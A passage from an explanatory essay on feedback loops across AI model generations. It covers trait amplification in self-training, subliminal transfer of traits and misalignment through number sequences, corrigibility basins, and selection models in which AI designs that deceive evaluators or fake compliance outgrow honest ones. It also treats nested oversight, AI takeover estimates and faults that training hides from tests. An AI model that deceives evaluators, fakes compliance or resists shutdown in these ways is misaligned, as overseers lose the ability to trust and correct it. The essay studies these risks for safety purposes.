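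Trait growth usually damaged the models. The most superstitiously optimistic one answered almost entirely in emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies. The judge still gave the emoji answers nearly the maximum score for the trait, so some of the measured amplification is better described as collapse. The 15-point threshold can also miss growth, because a seed model that scores above 85 cannot rise that far, and growth of two points per cycle would take eight cycles to reach it.

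### Restarting or inheriting weights

With DPO, however, some traits grew strongly when each cycle continued from its predecessor's weights. Superstitious optimism grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per cycle, and became extreme in some runs. The mystical tone also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, there was almost no growth, except in an aggressive setting with a constant learning rate and a large dataset. There, the trait grew at first but stopped growing after the second cycle.

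Simple loop maps can account for most of this. Let x be the strength of the trait relative to the original model, r the fraction of that strength a fresh model picks up by imitation, and g(x) the change in x from one cycle of preference training. The maps are an interpretation and do not come from the paper.

| Training | Starting weights | Loop map | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
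| Imitation | Original model | x′ = rx, with r at most about 1 | Mostly decay or persistence |
| Imitation | Predecessor | x′ = x | No added growth |
| Preference | Original model | x′ = g(x) | Mostly decay or persistence |
| Preference | Predecessor | x′ = x + g(x) | Frequent growth |

The second row shows that inheriting weights is not enough to cause growth. Growth requires both weights that retain the effects of earlier training and further training that pushes them in a consistent direction. A model that trains on its own outputs already fits them, so on average the training does not push it in any direction. Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when they repeated the document experiment with inherited weights, and hopelessness amplified about as often with inherited weights as with restarts.

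Suppose g(x) = 0.5x, up to a maximum of 1 per cycle, and x starts at 0.5. With restarts, x falls to 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. With inherited weights, it rises to 0.75, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53 and 3.53. If training is three times as strong, so that g(x) = 1.5x up to the same maximum, x in the restarted chain rises to 0.75 and then 1, much like the aggressive setting, and stays there because restarting limits the trait to what a single cycle can produce.

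The protection from restarting depends on limited training. DPO's parameter β sets the penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the cycle. With unlimited pairs and training to the exact optimum, each cycle would multiply the log-odds of the trait, relative to the original model, by 1/β with restarts and by 1 + 1/β with inherited weights. At β = 0.1, a typical value in the experiments, these multipliers are 10 and 11, so restarting would hardly help. But in the main experiments, each model was trained on at most 160 pairs per cycle, once each. Restarting also worked best for Wolf and colleagues in iterated RLHF, where optimization was also limited. Neither result shows that restarting would contain the trait under much stronger training.

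### Fifty generations with and without inherited weights

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison for much longer, but measured variety instead of a chosen trait. They retrained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, for 50 generations only on its own text. One chain restarted from the base model each generation, so that only the data carried over, while the other carried over the weights as well.

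Gu and colleagues measured variety by turning the models' answers into points in a 384-dimensional space and calculating the logarithm of a determinant that reflects how much volume the points span. The table shows the change in this logarithm since the start.

| Generation | Restarted from base | Inherited weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
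| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

By the end, squared spread averaged over the 384 directions had fallen to about 67% of its original value in the restarted chain and to about 2% in the other. The restarted chain behaves like x′ = ax + b with a below 1, since it approaches a resting level within about five generations and then fluctuates around it. That level is still poor, as the share of distinct word pairs in the chain's output fell from 73% to 33%.

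The two chains were indistinguishable after five generations, so an experiment that stopped there would have found no effect of inheriting weights. Many of the chains in Roe and colleagues' supervised experiments ran for only about six cycles, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree about imitation with inherited weights. Gu and colleagues' sampling rule may also contribute, because it discards unlikely words in every generation. Along a neutral direction, where x′ = x, even a small repeated push accumulates. The large swings in the inherited chain, such as the partial recovery at generation 35, are harder to explain with a one-dimensional map.

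### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In these experiments, the training text openly expressed the trait, so a developer could in principle filter that text out. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that filtering can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their procedure as giving a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then having it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. Misalignment can be passed on in the same way.

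Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let R be the matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Rd. One gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by

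ηRᵀRd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is ηdᵀRᵀRd = η|Rd|², which is never negative. This holds whether or not the data concern cats, so training on any data where the teacher's outputs have changed will move the student in the teacher's direction.

The result is local because it treats outputs as linear in the weights, which holds only for small changes, and evaluates the gradient at the shared starting point. After the first step, the student's derivatives are no longer those in R, so the sign is no longer guaranteed. If the two models start from different weights, their derivative matrices differ from the outset and the overlap can be negative. The theorem also shows only that the multiplier for the trait is not negative in one generation, not how large it is, so it cannot establish whether a chain preserves the trait.

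Tests of longer training suggest that imitation can keep pulling a student towards its teacher's traits after the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student was trained without digit labels, only to imitate three extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly, where chance is 10%. The imitation gradient pointed slightly towards better classification on 78% of steps, and its average cosine similarity with the classification gradient was only 0.0075. This small component still produced nearly all of the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed it, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the three outputs as well as before.

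Researchers disagree about how general the effect is in language models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrated it on seven new tasks and treats it as general. Nief and colleagues argue that it is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it reliably only with low-rank training, but they see this as evidence about the mechanism. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), they propose that the student learns a single vector that shifts its internal activations in the same way as the teacher's instruction.

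Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between models with different bases, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats a shared base as a requirement. Later work found that traits could transfer between different architectures when the data were ordinary language instead of numbers. A company's successive models often share a base, so traits could pass between them even if a shared base is required.

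Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher trait raises each student trait, and found clusters of related traits that strengthen one another. A monitor that checks only for the original trait could miss a related one.

### Ten generations of owls

Most of these studies stop after one student, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy write number sequences. They then kept only the digits and punctuation and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They repeated this step for each generation.

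When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original base model never did in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted in the direction of the teachers'. By generation ten, the shift was still 57.5% of the teachers'.

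The linear approximation behind the theorem predicts roughly this pattern. A student trained to convergence would recover the part of the teacher's change that affects the number sequences and lose the rest, and later students trained on the same prompts would lose nothing more. Real training stops before convergence, so each part of the change shrinks by its own multiplier at each generation. The parts with the smallest multipliers vanish first, so the decay slows over time. In the activations, the share retained per generation averaged 95.5% over generations one to five and 98.5% over the next five.

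Ten generations are too few to show where the decay ends. If the later retention rate of 98.5% stayed constant, the internal shift at generation 100 would be about 15% of the teacher's. Vo and colleagues' power-law fit, in which retention keeps rising, gives 45%. The decay could also stop before the shift reaches zero.

A behavioral test could miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations still pointed in the owl direction on every question. Adding the activation shift from one of these students to the original base model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, also without the system prompt. Mentions of owls are therefore a poor state variable for analyzing this loop's stability.

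The rates come from favorable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for having most of their output pass the filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

### Returning to the prior

A much older theorem describes what a chain of learners does in the long run, from any start. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner begins with the same prior, the probabilities P(h) that it gives to the possible languages h before seeing any data. It hears data d from its predecessor, updates to the posterior

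P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

and picks a language at random with these probabilities. It then speaks that language to the next learner.

The prior is a fixed point of this process. If a speaker's language is drawn from the prior, the language and data have the joint distribution P(h)P(d|h). Replacing h with a new draw from P(h|d) leaves that distribution unchanged, so the next speaker's language also follows the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to the prior from any start, provided that it can move between all the languages and does not cycle. For two languages, the multiplier is 1 − q₁₂ − q₂₁, where q₁₂ and q₂₁ are the probabilities that a learner switches in each direction. The loop map is linear in the probabilities, so the multiplier describes large deviations as accurately as small ones, and there is only one basin.

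An invented example shows how slow this can be. Suppose each model either has a trait or lacks it, with a 10% prior probability of having it. A sign of the trait appears in 90% of answers from a model that has it and in 10% of answers from a model that lacks it. The first model has the trait.

| Generation | Chance of the trait if each model sees one answer | If each model sees five answers |
|---|---|---|
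| 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 2 | 24% | 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 61% |

The multiplier is 0.39 with one answer and 0.95 with five. Both chains end at 10%, but the five-answer chain takes about a hundred generations to get there. This matches Roe and colleagues' finding that traits decay with little data and persist with more. A trait's persistence over 20 cycles is therefore no evidence that it won't eventually be forgotten.

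Evidence from larger models also fits the theorem, but only partly. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. They measured how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning. Chains that began with natural text peaked at 0.47 on this measure and ended at 0.31, while chains that began with artificially regular text peaked at 0.54 and ended at 0.33. The starting data therefore made little difference by the end. However, both scores rose before they fell, which a single multiplier between 0 and 1 cannot produce. A decline into degenerate text in both kinds of chain would also have brought their scores together.

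The theorem's main weakness as an explanation is its assumption that learners sample a language according to its probability. If they always pick the most probable language instead, the chain can exaggerate the prior. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language case, suppose that the languages agree on half of all inputs and speakers make errors 5% of the time. A language with any prior between 50% and 95% then ends up with about 95% of the speakers. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent in neural networks can resemble picking the most probable language. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

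Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they tested, so most of those traits weakened as the models returned to the base model's habits. A tendency that the base model already has could grow under the same process. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training amplifies a model's prior biases if the model learns in an approximately Bayesian way. Mild sycophancy in a base model is therefore more worrying than strong sycophancy added by fine-tuning. Roe and colleagues' original models already scored about 20 for sycophancy, but the experiments measured growth from seed models that had deliberately been made more sycophantic.

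The theorem also requires every generation to have the same prior. Restarting each generation from the same base model approximately meets this condition. If each model instead inherits its predecessor's weights, each round of training changes the next learner's starting point, so the prior can drift and the chain has no fixed distribution to converge to.

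## Iterated amplification and distillation, and the claim that corrigible successors correct themselves

Imitation alone cannot take a chain of models far beyond the abilities of the first. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, proposed a loop that should make each generation more capable while keeping its aims in line with those of the person in charge. He also argued that errors in the models' aims would tend to shrink from one generation to the next if the first models accept correction.

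### Amplify, imitate, repeat

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) summarizes the scheme, which repeats two steps. Each cycle starts with questions too hard for the current model. In the amplification step, a person splits a question into easier parts, gives each part to a copy of the model and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies can answer questions that neither could answer alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate this team, so that it gives the team's answers directly, using far fewer resources. The person then takes copies of the new model and moves on to harder questions.

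Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggested moves, a search that consulted the network many times found better ones, and the network then learned to imitate the search. The winner of each game gave that loop an outside signal. In Christiano's scheme, that signal is the person's judgment about how to split up questions and combine answers.

An error in one generation can reach the next through the copies. Let e be the share of questions that a model answers wrongly. While e is small, one cycle gives roughly

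e′ = ae + d

where d is the new error that each distillation adds and a is the factor by which amplification multiplies the old error.

The size of a depends on how well the person checks the copies. Suppose each question has five parts and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If the person checks nothing, the team is wrong about five times as often as a single copy, so a = 5. If the person corrects some of the wrong parts, a is five times the share left uncorrected. The table shows the results for d = 0.02 when the first model makes no errors.

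| Wrong parts caught | a | Error after 5 rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.8 | 7% | Settles at 10% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 10% | Grows by 2 points per round |
| 78% | 1.1 | 12% | Would pass 100% at round 19 |

The best and worst cases differ by only six percentage points in how often the person catches a mistake.

Asking several copies the same question can lower the multiplier a much further if their errors are independent. If three copies answer each part and the majority decides, a part is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, and a is 0 at e = 0. However, the basin of attraction is small. With d = 0.01, the error rate settles at 1.2%, but it grows if it exceeds 5.9%. By d = 0.02, the low resting state has disappeared in a fold bifurcation. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove. If all copies share a quarter of the model's errors, a is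 at least 1.25 unless someone checks the answers in another way.

Experiments have measured only parts of this loop. In the chain of owl-loving models, each distillation preserved most of the internal shift, so imitation alone may remove little of it. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of *a* for the full cycle, in which people split up the questions.

### Why corrigible systems might correct themselves

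An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what the system does and keep control of their resources. Such a system also helps ensure that AI systems continue to do these things.

His argument starts from how AI systems would design their successors. A system with goals of its own would normally prefer a successor that shares those goals. If it had inherited a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it would pass the distortion on, and each imperfect handover could add more. In the recursion, where e now measures the distance from the overseer's preferences, a is 1 and errors accumulate. A corrigible system instead prefers a successor that shares the overseer's preferences.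 Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Each generation then removes part of the distortion, so a is below 1.

Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so developers would only need to give an AI values close enough to the right ones to make it corrigible. He pictures successive systems as walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam. The walls of the ravine correspond to directions with multipliers below 1, and the floor to directions in which the systems can move freely, such as becoming more capable. He applies the same reasoning to amplification. A team of copies may have slightly different values than a single copy, but the team will keep trying to correct the difference unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

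How robust a system's corrigibility is depends on why the system is corrigible. Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It shuts down when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, and predicting that wish takes no deep knowledge of human values. An agent that accepted correction only as a means to long-term goals it shared with its overseer would be fragile, because a slight difference in those goals would make the two adversaries.

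Christiano called his reasoning "not at all formal". He granted that some small changes to a mind would make it fall, and said the task is to design systems whose likely successors stay in the ravine. He also wrote that if a system has to learn corrigibility, that corrigibility cannot by itself protect against reliability failures.

Max Harms makes a similar claim about a different design, CAST (Corrigibility as Singular Target), in which corrigibility is the AI's only goal. According to Wilbin's summary of a podcast with him, Harms thinks that additional goals, such as making the world good, give an AI reasons to resist shutdown. An AI that is almost corrigible would not want to protect its flaws, so its creators could gradually remove them. Here the corrections come mainly from people rather than from an AI that designs its successor, so a depends on how many flaws people can find. Harms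 said that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

### Stability in every direction

An equilibrium is an attractor only if small deviations from it shrink in every direction, and an AI system can change in a vast number of directions. If each direction independently had a 99.9% chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be about 90% for a hundred directions, 37% for a thousand and 0.005% for ten thousand. Critics have therefore doubted that corrigibility is an attractor.

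Defenders reply that the directions are not independent. An AI that notices and corrects its own drift would counter it in every direction at once. Training updates and deliberate self-modifications also move the system in relatively few directions, and instability in the others matters little if the system never moves in them. Valleys are common because one geological process shapes all their slopes, yet the calculation would rule them out, since the ground around the lowest point must rise in infinitely many compass directions.

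The critics answer that valleys are common, but a location chosen in advance, as corrigibility was, is rarely at the bottom of one. Gradient descent reliably lowers whatever loss the developers measure, but nobody can yet measure corrigibility well enough to train on it directly. Stability then depends on the AI monitoring itself, and learning can also change how it does that. In one of the critics' stories, an AI learns how much its supervisor loves a friend and comes to care about the friend too. It decides to obey the supervisor in everything unless she tries to hurt the friend. The AI is then no longer fully corrigible, but its new values give it no reason to correct the change.

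An invented example shows how a weakening monitor affects a basin. Let x be the deviation from corrigibility and m the share of it that the system removes each round, and suppose that deviations also wear down the monitoring, until m reaches 0:

x′ = (1 − m)x
m′ = m − 0.1x

At x = 0, the multipliers are 1 − m and 1, so the strength of the monitoring, m, is a neutral direction, meaning that a small change in m neither grows nor decays. If m starts at 0.20, the system recovers fully from a deviation of 0.08, but m falls to 0.16. The system also recovers fully from a second deviation of the same size, and m falls to 0.09. A third reduces m to zero, and 44% of that deviation remains permanently. Someone tracking only x would see two full recoveries before the failure and no sign that m was falling.

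The defenders' replies rebut the bare calculation, but they do not show that real systems have a mechanism that corrects errors in every direction and keeps working after further learning.

### The overseer's own errors

A perfectly corrigible AI moves towards its overseer's preferences, whatever they are. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that overseers can be wrong about values. They may, for example, give too much weight to a contemporary ideology or prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. The basin around corrigibility then leads to good outcomes only if human judgment, with the AI's help, also tends to correct itself. But if it does, other methods, such as teaching an AI human values directly, could also tolerate errors, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage over them.

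One reader replied that the basin is probably narrow in some directions and wide in others, so people who were careful enough would stay inside it. Another observed that the AI also shapes the people who correct it. The loop then resembles the model and scorer in the first section, which came to agree but kept their shared error. The same reader suspected that there are several stable outcomes, and that a society could reach any of them through steps that each seemed reasonable at the time.

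### Faults that tests do not reveal

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) accepts that developers can remove many faults by testing a system, working out what went wrong and fixing it. He objects that this process depends on visible faults, which will run out before the developers reach the faults that matter most.

He compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test their ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake can reveal leaks and drag but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. In the analogy, the ship on the lake is an AI system that has little control over its situation and has not thought about how to improve itself. The ship on the ocean is the same system after it has helped run ten large research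 projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own motives.

Gillen expects hidden faults to emerge at that point. A system might have a desire that it never considered while it had no way to satisfy it, or its good behavior might rest on habits that it abandons once it examines them.

Training can also hide faults. Developers can usually make a bad behavior disappear by training against examples of it, without knowing whether they have removed its cause. Suppose each round of testing removes 80% of the visible faults, but a tenth of these removals only teach the model to pass the test. A model that starts with 100 visible faults and 10 hidden ones has about 0.2 visible faults and 20 hidden ones after four rounds. The loop looks very stable in the tests, with a multiplier of 0.2, even though the number of hidden faults has doubled.

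One of Gillen's readers objected that an AI just entering the new conditions could notice that something is changing and warn its developers. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, but he expects many changes to be fast, because someone who examines a habit usually knows at once whether they endorse it. The reader replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened the developers to a pastor who tries to catch and redirect the process.

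Another reader argued that a more capable AI could do more of the correcting itself. In this reader's view, an AI that knows it serves someone whose interests it does not fully understand will ask questions, study people and learn from their complaints. Gillen replied that the flaws an AI corrects by itself were never the important ones. He worries about errors in "a reflectively consistent degree of freedom", meaning roughly that the AI would endorse its values on reflection whichever way they had turned out. This is a neutral direction for self-correction, which would neither shrink nor amplify such errors.

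Gillen considers the iterative path nearly certain to fail. He argues convincingly that passing tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave in very different conditions, but his case about how many hidden faults there will be is weaker. He estimates this by imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how plausible they are, and he acknowledges that he could overstate the risk this way. He also describes a possible good outcome, in which developers realize they can no longer find the faults that matter, pause, and turn to systems whose beliefs and desires they can read.

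Christiano sees a high risk too. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, described in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he warned of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals and people could no longer stop them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts his estimates at near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, and 10% within one year. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during a period of very rapid progress. These estimates are consistent with the 2017 argument, which concerned systems that are already roughly corrigible, because developers could start outside even a broad basin or leave it.

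### Alignment under selection

The arguments so far concern AI systems and people who try to correct errors. But models also change from one generation to the next because companies and users keep some and drop others, and this selection can favor errors.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI designs as a tree that branches in every generation and never returns to an earlier design, without assuming that a successor resembles its predecessor. Each program proposes its own successors, and people determine its fitness, the computing power they give its descendants. Since no design recurs, there is no reason to expect a steady state around which to linearize, and fitness can even fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing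 a "locked" copy of itself.

The fittest design may not be the most useful. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness, selection favors deception as well as real ability. Suppose one design earns 5 units of fitness through ability, while another earns 4 through ability and 2 through deception. If both copy themselves exactly and start in equal numbers, the deceptive design outnumbers the honest one 38 to 1 after twenty generations. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. His model excludes communication between AIs, and its AIs cannot adapt their designs to what people or other AIs do.

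Tests that people can improve over time might work better than fixed ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations of AI systems, each with its own set of beliefs. Each belief has a test score and a true value to the world, and systems with higher scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. When scores were unrelated to true value, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from an expected 25% to 35%. When scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

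In more complex simulations, Eicher compared several remedies with a baseline. Making the evaluator steadily better at recognizing true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both remedies with random mutations of beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, increased true value and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Beliefs in these simulations also act independently, unlike those of a real model.

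Another danger is that alignment disappears after people stop enforcing it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with competing AI lineages, such as model families. Each copy in a lineage either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which counts as aligned behavior, or spends everything on replication. In each generation, a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits all the copies with probability p. People then restore some of them and may favor the aligned ones. Selection favors the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth.

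In this model, alignment is a disadvantage in normal times and an advantage after a shock. If people restore only aligned copies and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favors an aligned share of p/c, up to 1. For p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, this is 40%. The share falls as the lineage's capacity to restore itself grows, and in this example it reaches zero when that capacity is 41% of what people provide. If people restore copies whether or not they are aligned, selection favors no alignment.

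Lo and Zhao prove that enforcement has no lasting effect on this outcome. If people's responses stay constant after enforcement ends, the population converges to the share that selection favors, provided a lineage of that type is present. If selection favors no alignment, the least aligned type takes over. With indiscriminate restoration, each generation without a shock multiplies the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed copies by 1 − c. If c = 0.05 and shocks are rare, the ratio falls to 7.7% of its initial value (0.95⁵⁰) after fifty AI generations, or about one human generation. A fully aligned population is an unstable fixed point, because a small self-directed minority grows by about 5% per generation.

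Where selection still favors some alignment, the decline can be too slow to notice. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which the aligned share eventually falls to between 20% and 48%. After fifty AI generations, the average share was still at least 87% in all three. The share took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the case, to come within five percentage points of its final value.

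Harsher enforcement can also backfire. In one of their examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of copies, real compliance reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and faking compliance reduces it by 15%. Copies that really comply grow fastest if the penalty for apparent misbehavior removes between 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. Copies that openly misbehave grow fastest if the penalty is weaker. A stronger penalty favors fakers, because evaluators sometimes penalize honest copies by mistake but never catch the fakers.

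Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They treat alignment as an inherited tendency to behave in a certain way, and the AI systems they model neither plan ahead nor redesign themselves.

The model therefore leaves out the self-correction on which Christiano's argument depends. A simple extension shows how strong that correction would have to be. Suppose that a small share u of lineages is not corrigible, and that corrigible lineages lose a fraction c of their growth because they stop to consult people. Suppose also that correction makes a fraction g of the other lineages corrigible again in each generation. Then

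u′ ≈ u(1 − g)/(1 − c)

and u shrinks only if g is greater than c. With a cost of 5%, people and corrigible AIs would have to find and repair more than one in twenty of the non-corrigible lineages in every generation, and those are the lineages least likely to help.

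## Using each generation of AI to oversee a stronger one

Developers can't repair a faulty model unless someone recognizes the fault. As models become more capable than the people who check them, developers may have to leave much of the checking to other models. In nested oversight, a model that people already trust checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, people trust it to check the next one. Christiano's amplification also proceeds in small steps, but it has each model imitate a team of its predecessors, while nested oversight only requires the predecessor to judge its successor.

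No overseer in such a chain faces a model far more capable than itself, but every step has to succeed.

### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's score is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

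p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

These scores measure skill at one oversight game, and that skill is related to general ability but not the same as it. Engels and colleagues fit the relationship with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game, and above a higher level, more general ability does not raise its score. Between those levels, the score rises with a constant slope. Overseers and the models they oversee have separate slopes. A slope of 1 means that 100 extra points of general ability add 100 points to the game score.

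The general gap is how far the final, strongest model exceeds the first overseer in general ability, and the domain gap is how far it exceeds the first overseer in game score. A chain of n steps divides the general gap into n equal parts, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 200. The overseer's lead at each step is then 200 − 400/n.

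| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success per step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67 | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | 100 | 64% | 17% |

Two steps barely improve on one, and further steps lower the overall chance of success. The overseer has a 200-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, so its lead over a stronger model stays below 200 points however small the steps are. Success per step therefore stays below 76%, and overall success falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

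Nesting works much better when the overseer has a large advantage at equal ability. If the general gap is 1,000 points and the domain gap is still 200, that advantage is 800 points. A single step still succeeds 24% of the time, but six steps succeed 86% of the time. The larger general gap makes oversight easier because the final model now needs 1,000 points of extra ability to get the same 200-point lead in the game, so weaker models along the way are easy to oversee. Engels and colleagues prove that, with both slopes at 1, a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage at equal ability. When the advantage is very large, the best step size is about 174 points.

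### Results from games and from a real chain

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from four games. In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to keep a fictional company's AI under control. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the calculated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

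The models dated from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these percentages are poor estimates for current systems. They also come from multiplying estimates for single steps, since nobody ran a whole chain. The slopes may be more informative. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the overseen models more than the overseers. As models improve, oversight should therefore become easier in Debate and harder in Backdoor Code.

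Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied part of this problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, testing five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

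The critic helped in three of the five pairs. It raised the judge's score by 16 points out of 100 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three pairs, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is the more important kind of error in a training loop, because it rewards the next model for flawed work. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

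In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. The models argued for what they believed, so the experiment is about catching mistakes and provides little evidence about catching deception.

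*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports an experiment with a chain of models, in which each model learned to solve chess puzzles from its predecessor's solutions and then supplied solutions for the next. The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters at the start of the chain to 14 billion at the end. A small network filtered each teacher's solutions by estimating, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each one was correct. The first teacher solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the solutions that passed the filter were correct.

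| How the final model learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| From the same number of known solutions | 40.0% |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| Directly from an 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, filtered | 48.2% |

The intermediate models added 4.1 points with the filter and 1.0 without it. This is good evidence that accuracy can increase along a chain, at least when the chain has an outside signal. Here the filter provided that signal, because it was trained on puzzles with known solutions. But the experiment measured accuracy and not honesty, since a weak chess player makes mistakes without trying to hide them.

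### When one failure is permanent

The earlier loops called for a test of whether small deviations shrink. In nested oversight, the main danger is a failure that nothing later undoes, where an untrustworthy model passes its check and then judges all its successors. Let s be the probability that no such failure has happened yet, and let p be the chance of one at each step. Then

s′ = (1 − p)s

This loop is stable by the usual test because its multiplier, 1 − p, is below 1, but its fixed point is s = 0, which means certain failure.

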